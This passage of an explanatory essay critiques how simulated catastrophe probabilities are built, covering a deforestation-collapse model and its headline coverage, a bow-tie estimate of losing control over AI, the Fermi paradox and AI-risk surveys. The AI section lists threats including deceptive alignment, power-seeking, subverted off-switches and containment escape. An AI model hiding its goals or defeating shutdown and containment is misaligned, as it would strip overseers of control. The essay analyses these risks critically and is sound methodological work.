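The formula also distinguishes runs that ever fall below the threshold from runs that end below it, which are easy to confuse. At 100 years, 46% of runs have been below the threshold at some time, but only 16% would be below it in the final year if all runs could continue. At 500 years, the figures are 58% and 9%. *A comparison of population viability measures* reports both kinds of share under different names. The choice between them doesn't matter for true extinction, which is permanent, but it matters a great deal for "collapse", which could mean a bad decade or a permanent loss.

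The threshold for catastrophe may have little evidence behind it. In *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral*, a study of a rare plant, the researchers say they set their threshold of 200 plants and seeds "conservatively but arbitrarily". Modellers of human society have even more freedom in choosing a threshold. According to *Footprints to singularity*, the population in the standard run of a 2004 version of World3 falls by 20 to 40% in the 50 years after its peak. One modeller might call that a collapse, while another might reserve the word for a loss of 90%. A well-known model of deforestation sets the threshold at the population peak, before any decline.

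### A race between forests and technology

In *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (*Scientific Reports*, 2020), the physicists Bologna and Aquino conclude that humanity has a less than 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, even in their most optimistic estimate. Their model has one part for people and forests and another for technology.

Two equations describe people and forests:

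dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

N is the number of people and R is the area of forest in square kilometres. Each square kilometre of forest can support β people, so the population limit is βR. Far below that limit, the population grows at a rate r of 1% a year. Growth stops at the limit, and above it the population shrinks. The forest regrows at a rate r′ of at most 0.1% a year, towards its original area R_c of 60 million square kilometres. Each person removes a fraction a₀ of the remaining forest every year. Forest losses between 2000 and 2012 give an estimate of one trillionth for a₀, so six billion people remove 0.6% a year.

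The equation for technology is

dT/dt = αTξ(t)

T is the level of technology, which the authors measure by energy use. ξ switches at random between 1, when technology grows, and 0, when it stands still. They set the growth rate α to 0.345 a year, which doubles T every two years. They took this rate from Moore's law, an observation about the number of components on a computer chip, and call it rather optimistic.

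A run starts with energy use of 10¹³ watts and succeeds if it reaches 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's entire output. The authors call this the Dyson limit, after a hypothetical structure that would surround a star and capture its energy. A run fails if the population first reaches its maximum, which the authors call the "no-return point" because they assume a disastrous collapse follows. They simulated 10,000 technology paths and counted the successes.

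They used two main values of β. Dividing an estimated maximum of 10 billion people by the original forest area gives about 170, which they consider more realistic. Fitting the equation to data on population growth gives 700 to 900.

| | β = 170 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| People the forest could support in 2000 | 6.8 billion | 28 billion |
| Time from 2000 to the no-return point | 22 years | 130 years |
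| Unbroken growth needed to reach the Dyson limit | 91 years | 91 years |
| Share of runs that succeed | 0 | below 10% |

Technology has no effect on the forest before a run succeeds, and the equations for people and forests contain no chance events. Every run with the same inputs therefore has the same deadline. The simulation measures how often a random technology path reaches the Dyson limit before that date, and counts every late path as a collapse. The same convention turned a 20% catastrophe share into a 60% failure share in the hazard-rate example.

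### Which choices produce the low share

Much of the result follows from arithmetic. Energy use must grow 40 trillion times to go from 10¹³ to 4 × 10²⁶ watts. That takes 45 doublings, or 91 years at one doubling every two years. When β is 170, the deadline comes after 22 years, so every run fails whatever the random numbers are. To succeed in time, energy use would have to double about every six months without a pause. This is consistent with the paper's plot, where success becomes possible only when α is above 1.5.

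Random pauses matter when β is 700, because technology then has to grow for 91 of the 130 years available, or 70% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about how often technology grows. Its formula for the average time to success assumes growth half the time, which gives 180 years. The methods section describes pauses that average one year and spells of growth that average four. Technology would then grow 80% of the time, and the average time to success would be about 114 years, which is before the deadline.

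The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The following shares are calculated from the paper's equations. If growth and pauses both last four years on average, fewer than 2% of runs meet the 130-year deadline. If pauses average one year instead, about 98% do. The deadline matters just as much. Solving the equations from the stated starting values puts the population peak nearer 120 years than 130, which would reduce the 98% to about 80%. Starting with 7.5 billion people, the paper's figure for the current population, brings the peak forward to about 97 years, and almost no runs succeed. The published share of under 10% could come from growth half the time or from an earlier deadline. Either way, the model is close to the point where the outcome switches between mostly failure and mostly success.

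Bologna and Aquino's plots also show this sensitivity. They varied α from 0.01 to 4.4 and the rate of forest use over a thirtyfold range. Success is possible only above a critical α, which rises with forest use and falls as β rises. The 10% figure is therefore the result for one set of assumptions, Moore's law with β = 700, and it changes sharply as those assumptions change.

A follow-up by the same authors, *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021), moved that point. It let the population growth rate fall by 1.7% a year, in line with data since 1960 and United Nations projections. With β at 700 and technology still following Moore's law, the chance of avoiding collapse rose to more than 90%. With constant population growth, the 2021 paper gives a chance of 10–20%, although the 2020 paper gave less than 10% for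 the same stated values. The chance stayed very low for β below 600, which the authors regard as more realistic.

The definition of success matters at least as much as any of these inputs. If a thousandfold rise in energy use were enough to end dependence on forests, 20 years of growth would achieve it, and nearly every run with β = 700 would succeed. Aquino told VICE's *Theoretical Physicists Say 90% Chance of Societal Collapse Within Several Decades* that the Dyson sphere stands for an amount of energy, which another source, such as nuclear fusion, could supply. The required amount would still be about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The paper doesn't explain why replacing the services of forests would take so much energy.

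The assumed speed of progress is also extreme, but it makes success easier. Under Moore's law, energy use grows by 41% a year. At 2% a year, which is closer to the historical growth of world energy use, reaching the Dyson limit would take about 1,600 years, and no run would succeed under either value of β. The success share therefore depends on how an implausibly distant goal compares with an implausibly fast rate of progress, and we can learn little about forests from it.

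### A collapse that begins as a slow decline

The deadline depends on treating the population peak as a collapse. Bologna and Aquino write that a "rapid disastrous collapse" follows the peak, but their equations give a gradual decline. With β at 170, the population falls by about 6% in the first 50 years after the peak and 19% in the first 100. With β at 700, it falls by 11% and 32% over the same periods. The population eventually settles near one billion, which would be a terrible loss, but this takes many centuries. World3's standard run loses more people in 50 years than either version of this model.

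The paper uses the peak on the grounds that a population in a badly damaged environment would be unlikely to decline in an orderly way. That may be right, since food shortages could lead to war. But the simulation doesn't include war or disorder, so the violent collapse is an assumption the paper adds to the simulation's result.

Their preferred value of β also conflicts with population data. Starting from 6 billion people in 2000, the equations with β = 170 give a peak of about 6.1 billion in the early 2020s. The paper gives the actual population as about 7.5 billion, more than the 6.8 billion that the forest could supposedly support at the start. The actual population had therefore already passed the model's no-return point without the decline the model requires. The higher β avoids this contradiction but makes the deadline more than a century later.

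Mereconomics, an economics blog, published a rerun of the model. The blog's author, who works on renewable resources, objected that people in the model never use less forest in response to its loss. The rerun let forest use per person fall by a fixed percentage each year. With β at 700, a fall of 0.5% a year meant the population exceeded its limit about 50 years later, and a fall of 1% kept it from exceeding the limit at all. With β at 170, preventing this took a fall of at least 5% a year. The blog's author concluded that the 10% figure was too pessimistic, but agreed that hard ecological limits exist. The author also noted that the population in this model can shrink only by exceeding its limit, so it cannot decline peacefully through smaller families.

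Bologna and Aquino partly anticipated this objection. They call their constant rates a rough approximation and defend it by arguing that large changes within two to four decades are hard to imagine without very strong collective efforts. That defence fits the version with β = 170, but the chance of just under 10% comes from the version with β = 700, in which societies have 130 years to change. The 2021 follow-up allowed population growth to slow but kept forest use per person constant, so it doesn't answer the blog's objection.

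Net forest loss had begun to slow, falling from 78,000 square kilometres a year in the 1990s to 47,000 between 2010 and 2020, according to United Nations figures cited by VICE. Bologna and Aquino's estimate for 2000 to 2012 works out at about 192,000 a year. The two aren't fully comparable, because the UN figure subtracts new forest, but a model that runs for a century should use the net change. The paper's regrowth term adds only about 13,000 square kilometres a year at the start, far too little to make up the difference.

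### From under 10% to "90% within several decades"

The paper came out in May 2020. That summer, VICE reasoned that a less than 10% chance of avoiding collapse "would seem to indicate" a more than 90% chance that industrial civilisation will collapse. Subtracting from 100% is valid inside the model, where every run ends in either success or collapse. Applied to the real world, it counts every future without a Dyson sphere as a collapse, including one in which people protect the remaining forests.

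The headline then added a date from a different version of the model. The share just under 10% comes from the version with β = 700, where the deadline is 130 years away. The 20 to 40 years comes from the version with β = 170, and is an average over failed runs in which technology grows faster than Moore's law. *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (2022), an introduction to the mathematics, distinguishes the average time to reach any ending from the average time among runs that reach a particular one. The 20 to 40 years is the second kind of average, so it can't be combined with a share from other runs. Neither version gives a 90% chance of collapse within several decades.

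VICE is only partly to blame, because Bologna and Aquino's conclusion puts the 10% figure next to a warning that only "a few decades" remain. VICE's article, though not its headline, also explained that the model assumes current trends continue unchanged and that the 10% refers to developing the technology in time.

Other outlets repeated the combined claim with fewer conditions. Futurism's *We have a few decades left before an irreversible collapse* reported that even the "rosiest projections" show a 90% chance of catastrophe, and that society could end within 20 to 40 years. EcoWatch described the result as society's chance of surviving the climate crisis, although the model does not include climate. In Argentina, El Heraldo's *Dos científicos predicen el colapso de nuestra civilización* said two scientists predicted that civilisation would collapse within 40 years. Ahmed, who wrote the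 VICE story, restored one condition in *Deforestation is driving 90% chance of collapse in decades* (2020), stating that the 90% applies "if deforestation continues" and noting that deforestation had been slowing for two decades.

Headlines about other scenarios have also dropped the conditions. Science Feedback, which asks scientists to review news stories, examined one that announced a high likelihood of civilisation ending within 30 years. The climate scientist Richard Betts replied that the underlying report described a scenario, in which the process leading to collapse only began around 2050. More recently, headlines about the world's population halving by 2064 drew on work by the physicist Alessio Zaccone. He told Spalding, in *Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064*, that the result was a "stress test" of his equations and that he didn't consider it the most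 likely outcome.

An accurate headline for the deforestation paper would have said that fewer than 10% of simulated futures reach the energy output of the Sun within about 130 years, if forest use per person never changes and population growth never slows for any other reason.

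## Trace the input ranges and how they are combined

Bologna and Aquino ran their deforestation model with one set of input values at a time. Other modellers sample all the inputs together and report the middle result with an interval around it. A narrow interval can come from good knowledge of the inputs, as readers tend to assume, or from combining many poorly known inputs as if they were independent.

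### A bow-tie model of losing control over AI

A June 2026 preprint estimates a 12.8% chance of losing human control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The researchers started from a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in industrial safety. It places the unwanted event at the knot, six threats that could cause it on the left, and six possible consequences on the right. Preventive barriers, such as safety audits, may stop a threat before it causes the event, and mitigative barriers, such as emergency shutdown protocols, may limit the damage afterwards.

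Each threat has a base probability, which is the chance that it arises before any barrier acts. Each barrier has a chance of failing when someone needs it. The researchers multiply the base probability by the failure chances of the two or three barriers on that threat's path, then add up the six paths:

P(loss of control) = sum over the six threats of (base probability × product of the barriers' failure chances)

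The first threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Its base probability is 15%. The barriers are containment, with a 60% chance of failure, limits on computing power (40%), and alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI act as people intend (45%). The threat therefore contributes 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 1.6%.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Failure chances of its barriers | Chance it gets through |
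|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (AI that hides its real goals) | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of the wrong values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |
| Total | 89% | | 12.4% |

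The inputs come from the preprint's appendix. The last column is a recalculation, as are the other shares below unless the text credits them to the researchers. The column adds up to slightly more than 12.4% because of rounding.

The published 12.8% is a little higher because the researchers used a range for each input instead of only its central value. They gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value, then drew 1,000 times from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at either end. For four of the six threats, the range extends further above the most likely value than below it, so the average draw gives about 12.9%.

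Adding the paths' probabilities is correct only if no two threats can both get through, which the researchers assume. This assumption has little effect on the total. If the threats were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 11.8%. But the assumption conflicts with the ranges. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add to more than 100%, and the six base probabilities add to 128% at their high values. Their sum exceeds 100% in roughly 9% of random draws.

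### Why the interval is so narrow

The model gives a 4.3% chance of losing control when every input is at its low value and a 30.1% chance when every input is at its high value. The published interval covers about 3 of the 26 percentage points between those two results.

The left side of the bow-tie has 23 inputs, six for threats and 17 for barriers, and the computer draws each one independently. High draws for some inputs are usually partly cancelled by low draws for others. The chance that all six threats land in the top tenth of their distributions in the same draw is one in a million. The result for each of the six threat paths typically varies by 20 to 24% of its own size, but their sum varies by only about 9%. Splitting the threats into more independent paths, each with equally vague inputs, would narrow the interval further without adding any information.

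Drawing each input independently assumes that an error in one is unrelated to errors in the others, but these inputs have common causes. Someone who has underestimated how capable AI will be by 2070 has probably also underestimated self-improvement, power-seeking and deception, and overestimated most of the barriers. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, each within its own published range, the 90% interval would run from 6.4% to 23.5%.

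Some inputs are the same control under different labels, so the 17 barriers consist of only 11 different controls. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each appear on three paths, while monitoring and international governance each appear on two. In a single draw, the simulation can give limits on computing power a 32% chance of failing against one threat and a 48% chance against another. A control could work better against some threats than others, but evidence that governments enforce limits on computing power badly would count against those limits on every path. Drawing one value for each repeated control and using it on every path where the control appears would widen the interval by about a fifth.

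Independence doesn't fully explain why the published interval is so narrow. Drawing from the appendix's ranges independently should give an interval of roughly 11% to 15%, which is slightly wider, and nothing in the preprint explains the difference.

The researchers' own sensitivity test shows how much drawing the inputs independently understates the uncertainty. They set the six base probabilities to their low values together, then to their high values, and left the barriers unchanged. The chance of losing control rose from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the 90% interval. The two ranges measure different things, because the test uses extreme values and the interval leaves out the most extreme tenth of the results. But the test moved only six of the 23 inputs. A reader who saw only the interval would think 17.9% was practically impossible, though it only requires the estimates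 of the threats to be too optimistic in general.

The preprint's abstract says the narrow intervals "reflect model consistency", which is fair, but the conclusion goes further and treats them as a sign of robustness. The researchers also contrast their interval with an expert range of 10 to 80% and credit the model with greater consistency. But the experts disagree about the inputs, and the simulation's interval is narrow because it averages over that kind of disagreement.

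### Barriers that fail together

Inputs can also depend on each other because the barriers on a path may tend to fail in the same futures. This would matter even if the modeller knew every failure chance exactly. Multiplying 60%, 40% and 45% gives a 10.8% chance that all three barriers against self-improvement fail, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. An AI capable enough to escape containment might also be able to get around the limits on computing power and fool the people who check its alignment.

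All three barriers can't fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the chance of a joint failure is at most 40%. If the barriers on every path fail together as often as their failure chances allow, the chance of losing control rises from 12.4% to 37.7%. If at least one barrier on each path always holds, the chance is zero. The central inputs are compatible with any value from zero to 37.7%, and the researchers get 12.4% by assuming independence.

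A small amount of dependence between the failures can push the chance of losing control above the published interval. If the failures overlap as much as possible in one future out of ten and are independent in the other nine, the chance is 15.0%. If they overlap that much in one future out of four, it is 18.8%.

In safety engineering, defence in depth means using several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far this can work for AI by comparing seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique might not provide safety. The more the techniques' failure modes overlap, the less each extra technique adds. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, using several would be no safer than using one.

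The bow-tie researchers state the independence assumption and warn that it may underestimate correlated failures. They also attribute the slightly longer upper tail of their results partly to possible cascading failures, but the simulation cannot produce these because no barrier in it can affect another. The tail comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from the lopsided ranges of the threats.

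Modellers can allow for dependence by estimating how often each barrier after the first fails in futures where the earlier ones have already failed. For example, they would estimate how often limits on computing power fail once containment has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the rates along the first path are 60%, 60% and 80%. All three barriers then fail 28.8% of the time, and the path contributes 4.3% instead of 1.6%. Experts may find these conditional rates harder to estimate, but multiplying them is valid whether or not the barriers are independent.

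### Where the ranges came from

The appendix gives a source or a reason for each input, which many models lack. For 16 of the 23 inputs on the left side, the notes describe a value or range as inferred from a source, and for 12 of those 16 they state that no direct quotation supports it. One note bases the 18% base probability of power-seeking on a survey whose median respondent put the risk of human extinction at 5%, but it gives no calculation linking the two numbers. The failure range for containment is based partly on role-playing experiments in which a person pretending to be a confined AI tried to persuade a guard to release it.

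Every preventive barrier has a range that extends exactly 10 percentage points on either side of its central value. This width is probably a convention, since researchers are unlikely to be equally uncertain about hardware failsafes, treaties and methods of reading an AI's internal workings. For international governance, the notes give a range of 40 to 60%, but the simulation used 45 to 65%. This small discrepancy raises the central value from 50% to 55% for a control that appears on two paths.

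The researchers offer the agreement between their result and expert estimates as support for the model, but many of the inputs come from the same experts. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI appears in the notes for both self-improvement and the failure of alignment techniques. His figure is for the risk of an existential catastrophe, not for a single threat or barrier. If the inputs come from estimates of about 10%, a result of 12.8% is weak evidence that the model is right.

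In their stated limitations, the researchers call their estimates subjective and highly uncertain. They chose loss of control because, of the scenarios they considered, only that one had enough published probabilities. They leave out other dangers from AI, such as misuse in which humans keep control. The 12.8% excludes any pathway missing from the diagram, however wide the input ranges are.

### A probability in every iteration

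Each of the preprint's 1,000 iterations drew a set of inputs and calculated a probability of loss of control, such as 11.9% or 13.6%. The median of those probabilities was 12.8%. The preprint describes this result as the barriers "avoiding loss of control in ~87% of simulations", which is a slip, because no iteration simulated a future in which control was either lost or kept. If the iterations had been simulated futures with their own outcomes, the share calculated from 1,000 of them would have had a Monte Carlo error of about one percentage point.

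The right side of the bow-tie has a more serious problem. As evidence that mitigation usually works, the abstract gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost. But the formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the chance that its barriers fail and by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the 1.85 already includes the 87% chance that control is never lost. Without the 12.8% factor, the central values add up to about 14. The total can exceed 10 because the formula adds the scores of six consequences that could all occur in the same future. The low score is therefore no reason to expect a loss of control to be mild.

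### Grids as hidden weights

Some modellers avoid choosing a distribution by running the model at every point on a grid of inputs. If they then report a share of all runs, they are in effect using a distribution that gives every grid point the same weight.

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is constant and lies between 0.1% and 10%, and each run lasts 30 years. One modeller tries 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and so on up to 10%. Half of these settings are above 5%, and 69% of runs end in catastrophe. Another modeller spaces the settings by equal ratios, with as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and 36% of runs end in catastrophe. Both modellers cover the same range, and neither has said which risks are more likely.

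The same issue affects a published simulation of technological progress. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, represent a society's technology as a string of zeros and ones and its needs and problems as another. The closer the match between the two strings, the more effective the technology. The society's resources in each generation are

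R = (complexity of needs × E) − (complexity of technology × (1 − E))

Complexity is the length of a string, and E is the quality of the match, from 0 to 1. Ambitious needs can therefore yield large resources, but a complicated technology that doesn't meet those needs uses up a lot of them. The society uses its resources to try random changes to either string.

Two parameters, one for technology and one for needs, control which changes the society keeps. When a parameter is near 0, the society adopts almost every change to the corresponding string, good or bad, and when it is near 1, the society adopts almost only changes that improve the match. Winters and Charbonneau varied both parameters between 0.01 and 0.99 and simulated 1,000 societies at each combination. A society that used up its resources, including an initial reserve of 100, could not recover, and its run ended. Other runs stopped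 after 10,000 generations or when complexity reached 10,000.

About 98% of all runs ended in failure. At the most successful combination, with technology at 0.95 and needs at 0.80, 11.4% of societies lasted 10,000 generations, so about 89% failed. With both parameters at 0.01, every society failed. The 98% is an average over all the combinations, so changing the grid would change it without changing how any simulated society behaves. It would fall towards 89% if the grid covered only the area around the best combination, and rise towards 100% if the grid included more combinations near 0.01.

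Failure is the usual ending in this model however a reader weights the points on the grid, because between 89% and 100% of societies fail at every point and an average can't fall outside that range. The share that survives is much less certain. It is about 2% over the whole grid but nearly six times as high at the best point. Winters and Charbonneau don't regard all the combinations as equally plausible. They think the most likely route to lasting growth is one in which societies gradually become more selective about both technology and needs. Weighting the runs towards that route would give a different share, which nobody has calculated.

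### Point values and the Fermi paradox

Replacing single values with ranges can also overturn a result. The best-known case concerns the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why people see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Astronomers often approach it with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. With typical guesses, the product is large, so the lack of any sign looks like a paradox.

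In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from treating the guesses as certain. They begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

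If the computer draws each factor from its range instead, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of draws. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. A few draws with thousands of civilisations raise that average, but the median is only about nine, and many draws give far less than one. A couple of very low factors are enough to empty the galaxy, while no factor can exceed twice its midpoint.

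Sandberg and colleagues used ranges they considered realistic and found an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. The expected number was below one in 52% of draws. Most of the effect comes from the rate at which life begins, which they modelled as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The expected number was still below one in 41% of draws when every other factor was fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature.

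The 52% therefore depends on their judgement of how little anyone knows about the origin of life. As a check, they replaced their own ranges with values sampled from earlier papers, and the share fell to 30%. An empty galaxy would still be unsurprising at that figure, so their argument holds with either set of inputs. They also treated the factors as independent. They acknowledge earlier work showing that strong enough correlations can affect related arguments, but found only a modest effect in the two cases they tested, gamma-ray bursts and life spreading between planets.

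### The same argument applied to AI risk

Bates applied this method to AI, starting from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe into six steps: (1) AI systems capable of advanced planning become feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the six can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. Carlsmith's own values gave about a 5% probability of catastrophe.

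Bates's essay collected answers to the six questions from 42 people, drew one answer to each question at random, and multiplied the six to make a synthetic forecast. After 5,000 repetitions, about a third of the forecasts were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 odds (the 5,000th root of their product), converted back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65%.

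Readers of the essay objected that the ordinary average is the right one for the chance of a catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, then 25 out of 100 such cases should end in catastrophe, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. In the essay's own distribution, a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35% adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%.

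An example shows how uncertainty affects a risk calculated by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. If each step has a 60% chance, the risk is 4.7%. Now suppose the modeller is unsure, and each step is equally likely to have a 30% or a 90% chance, independently of the others.

| What the modeller assumes about the six steps | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
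| Each is 30% or 90%, independently | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| All are 30% or all are 90% | no single middle value | 26.6% |

In the second row, the median falls by more than half but the mean does not change. Anyone who looked only at the median would conclude that being less certain about AI lowers the risk. A team that built an interactive version of Carlsmith's report in Analytica modelling software found the same pattern. As they increased the uncertainty around Carlsmith's six values, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed.

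The team also explained why the argument works for the Fermi paradox but doesn't lower the risk from AI. The chance that the galaxy is empty depends on how often the number of civilisations comes out very low. Wider ranges produce more very low draws, so they make an empty galaxy more likely. But the chance of a catastrophe is the mean risk over all the draws, so having more low-risk draws doesn't reduce it if the high-risk draws offset them.

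The fall in the median also depends on whether the modeller lists the steps needed for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose that humanity survives only if six safeguards all work, each with a 60% chance. The chance of survival is then 4.7%. With the same uncertainty as before, the median chance of survival falls to 2.0% and the median risk of catastrophe rises from 95% to 98%, so uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether catastrophe or survival needs more things to happen, and adding ranges to either version can't settle that.

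The last row of the table shows that dependence can change the mean as well. For two uncertain inputs, the average of their product is

average of xy = (average of x × average of y) + covariance of x and y

where the covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together. With six inputs that move in complete agreement, the mean risk is more than five times the independent result. Bates's sampling mixed answers from different people and so removed any tendency for one person to give high or low answers throughout. Multiplying each person's own six answers before combining them gave about 2.3% instead of 1.6%, although missing answers may explain some of the gap. The essay's figure was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When a reader suggested trimming them, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

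In a comment on the essay, Bates defended the focus on the spread by comparing the problem to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. The average fire risk may be 10% a year, but each house has a risk of either 1% or 50%, so finding out who wired it is more useful than acting on the average. That is a good reason to publish the whole distribution if it describes different states of the world, but a survey can't guarantee that it does. One respondent may answer 50% because the outcome seems like a coin toss, and another because the problem seems either very easy or nearly impossible. Resampling can't recover this difference because both gave the same answer.

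## Run a sensitivity analysis over the whole input space

The bow-tie model of losing control over AI has 23 inputs on its left side. A sensitivity analysis can show which of them deserve more research, which a reader can't tell from the model's published interval. An uncertainty analysis only measures how much the result varies. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists four uses for sensitivity analysis: understanding a system, finding inputs that modellers can hold constant or drop, deciding which new data to collect, and comparing decisions.

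A sensitivity analysis of a simulated share has six steps. The modeller chooses the output to analyse, sets a range for each input, screens out the inputs that have little effect on it, divides the output's variation among the rest, maps the input values that lead to failure, and checks whether a new sample gives the same results. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) describe a similar procedure in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* and expect modellers to repeat some of the steps. These steps require varying the inputs together, but many modellers still vary them one at a time.

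### What a one-at-a-time analysis misses

Modellers often present a one-at-a-time analysis as a tornado chart, like the one in the bow-tie preprint. They move each input in turn to its lowest and highest values and plot the effects as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. These charts are common in health economics. YHEC's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016) calls one-at-a-time analysis the simplest form of sensitivity analysis and notes that it ignores correlations between inputs.

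A tornado chart can also miss an important input entirely. In the safety-margin model with zero drift, the good share is 50% whether the volatility is 0.2 or 0.1, so a chart centred there gives volatility a bar of zero length. But at a drift of +1%, the lower volatility raises the good share by 26 points, and at −1% it cuts the share by 26 points. Drift and volatility interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

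Interactions matter most for rare catastrophes. Suppose a technology has a capability score and its safeguards have a safety score, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A catastrophe occurs if capability exceeds safety by more than 0.8. Starting from 0.5 for both, changing either score alone never makes the gap larger than 0.5, so a one-at-a-time analysis finds no catastrophes. When both scores vary independently, 2% of combinations end in catastrophe.

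The space left unexplored by varying one input at a time grows quickly with the number of inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) make this argument geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the possible combinations form a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the ball that touches the faces.

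| Number of inputs | Part of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.000002% |

Even these figures overstate the coverage, because the moves follow only a few straight lines through the ball. But an unexplored corner is a problem only if the modeller can't work out what happens there. In a linear model, the effect of moving several inputs together is the sum of their separate effects, so a one-at-a-time analysis is enough. A simulated share is rarely a linear function of the inputs, since it can't go below 0% or above 100% and often changes fastest near a balance point.

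For the same reason, an effect measured at one point may be a poor estimate of the average effect. In the safety-margin model with a volatility of 0.2, an extra percentage point of drift raises the good share by 12 points when drift starts at zero, but by an average of 8.5 points across drifts from −5% to +5%. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated epidemics, where averaging over plausible inputs reduced the expected effect of an intervention. Planners who allowed for this uncertainty would choose more vaccination and a larger cut in contacts, because each measure might do less than the base case suggested.

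### How often researchers make this mistake

For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) took the 20 most cited articles from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields and reviewed the 280 that contained a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time and 41% used a global method. The rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the articles used a model they could identify as linear.

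The review's conclusion gives a more alarming figure, that up to 65% of the articles use inadequate methods. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) had explained the count in a preprint with the same title. They found 57 articles that varied one input at a time in a nonlinear model, and another 125 in which they couldn't determine either the method or whether the model was linear. Counting both groups as flawed gives 65%, leaving out the unclear articles gives 37%, and assuming the unclear articles are sound gives 20%. Most of the articles in the 65% are therefore there because their reporting was unclear. Even the lowest estimate, 20%, is high for articles that other researchers are likely to copy.

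The reviewers suggest several reasons why the practice continues. When only one input moves, any change in the result must come from it. Moving many inputs together makes a model more likely to crash, although this helps find mistakes in the code. A full analysis may also produce a wider range of results than the people who commissioned the model want to see. In medicine, researchers often sample all the inputs to measure the overall uncertainty, then publish a tornado chart to explain it. Plotting the result against each input in the existing sample would be more informative.

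Newer papers describe the same habits in particular fields. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that researchers often skip global sensitivity analysis, or do only part of it, when a simulation needs a lot of computing time. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* (2025) says that analysts of Bayesian networks, which link events through conditional probabilities, have traditionally changed one probability at a time and so missed the effects of changing several together.

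### Separate uncertain inputs from chance

For a model with random events, the output to analyse is the share of runs that end in catastrophe when the inputs are held fixed. If the modeller instead drew new inputs for every run and labelled each run 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, each label would depend on luck as well as on the inputs.

Two nested loops separate the effects of uncertainty about the inputs from the effects of randomness. The outer loop draws a set of inputs, and the inner loop runs the model many times with those inputs and different random numbers. The modeller records the share of runs that end in catastrophe, then draws the next set. Newman and colleagues explain that more data can reduce ignorance about an input but not true randomness, so research can narrow only the variation between sets.

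If p is the share at a given set of inputs, the variance of a single label has two parts:

variance of a label = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

When the ten-point society's chance of a good year is uncertain, p is equally likely to be 50%, 11.9% or 1.7%. The average of p(1 − p), which is the variance due to randomness, is 0.124. The variance of p, which is due to the inputs, is 0.043. Randomness therefore accounts for 74% of the variance of a label. The chance of a good year is the only uncertain input, but it would account for only 26% of the variance in an analysis of labels, compared with all of it in an analysis of shares.

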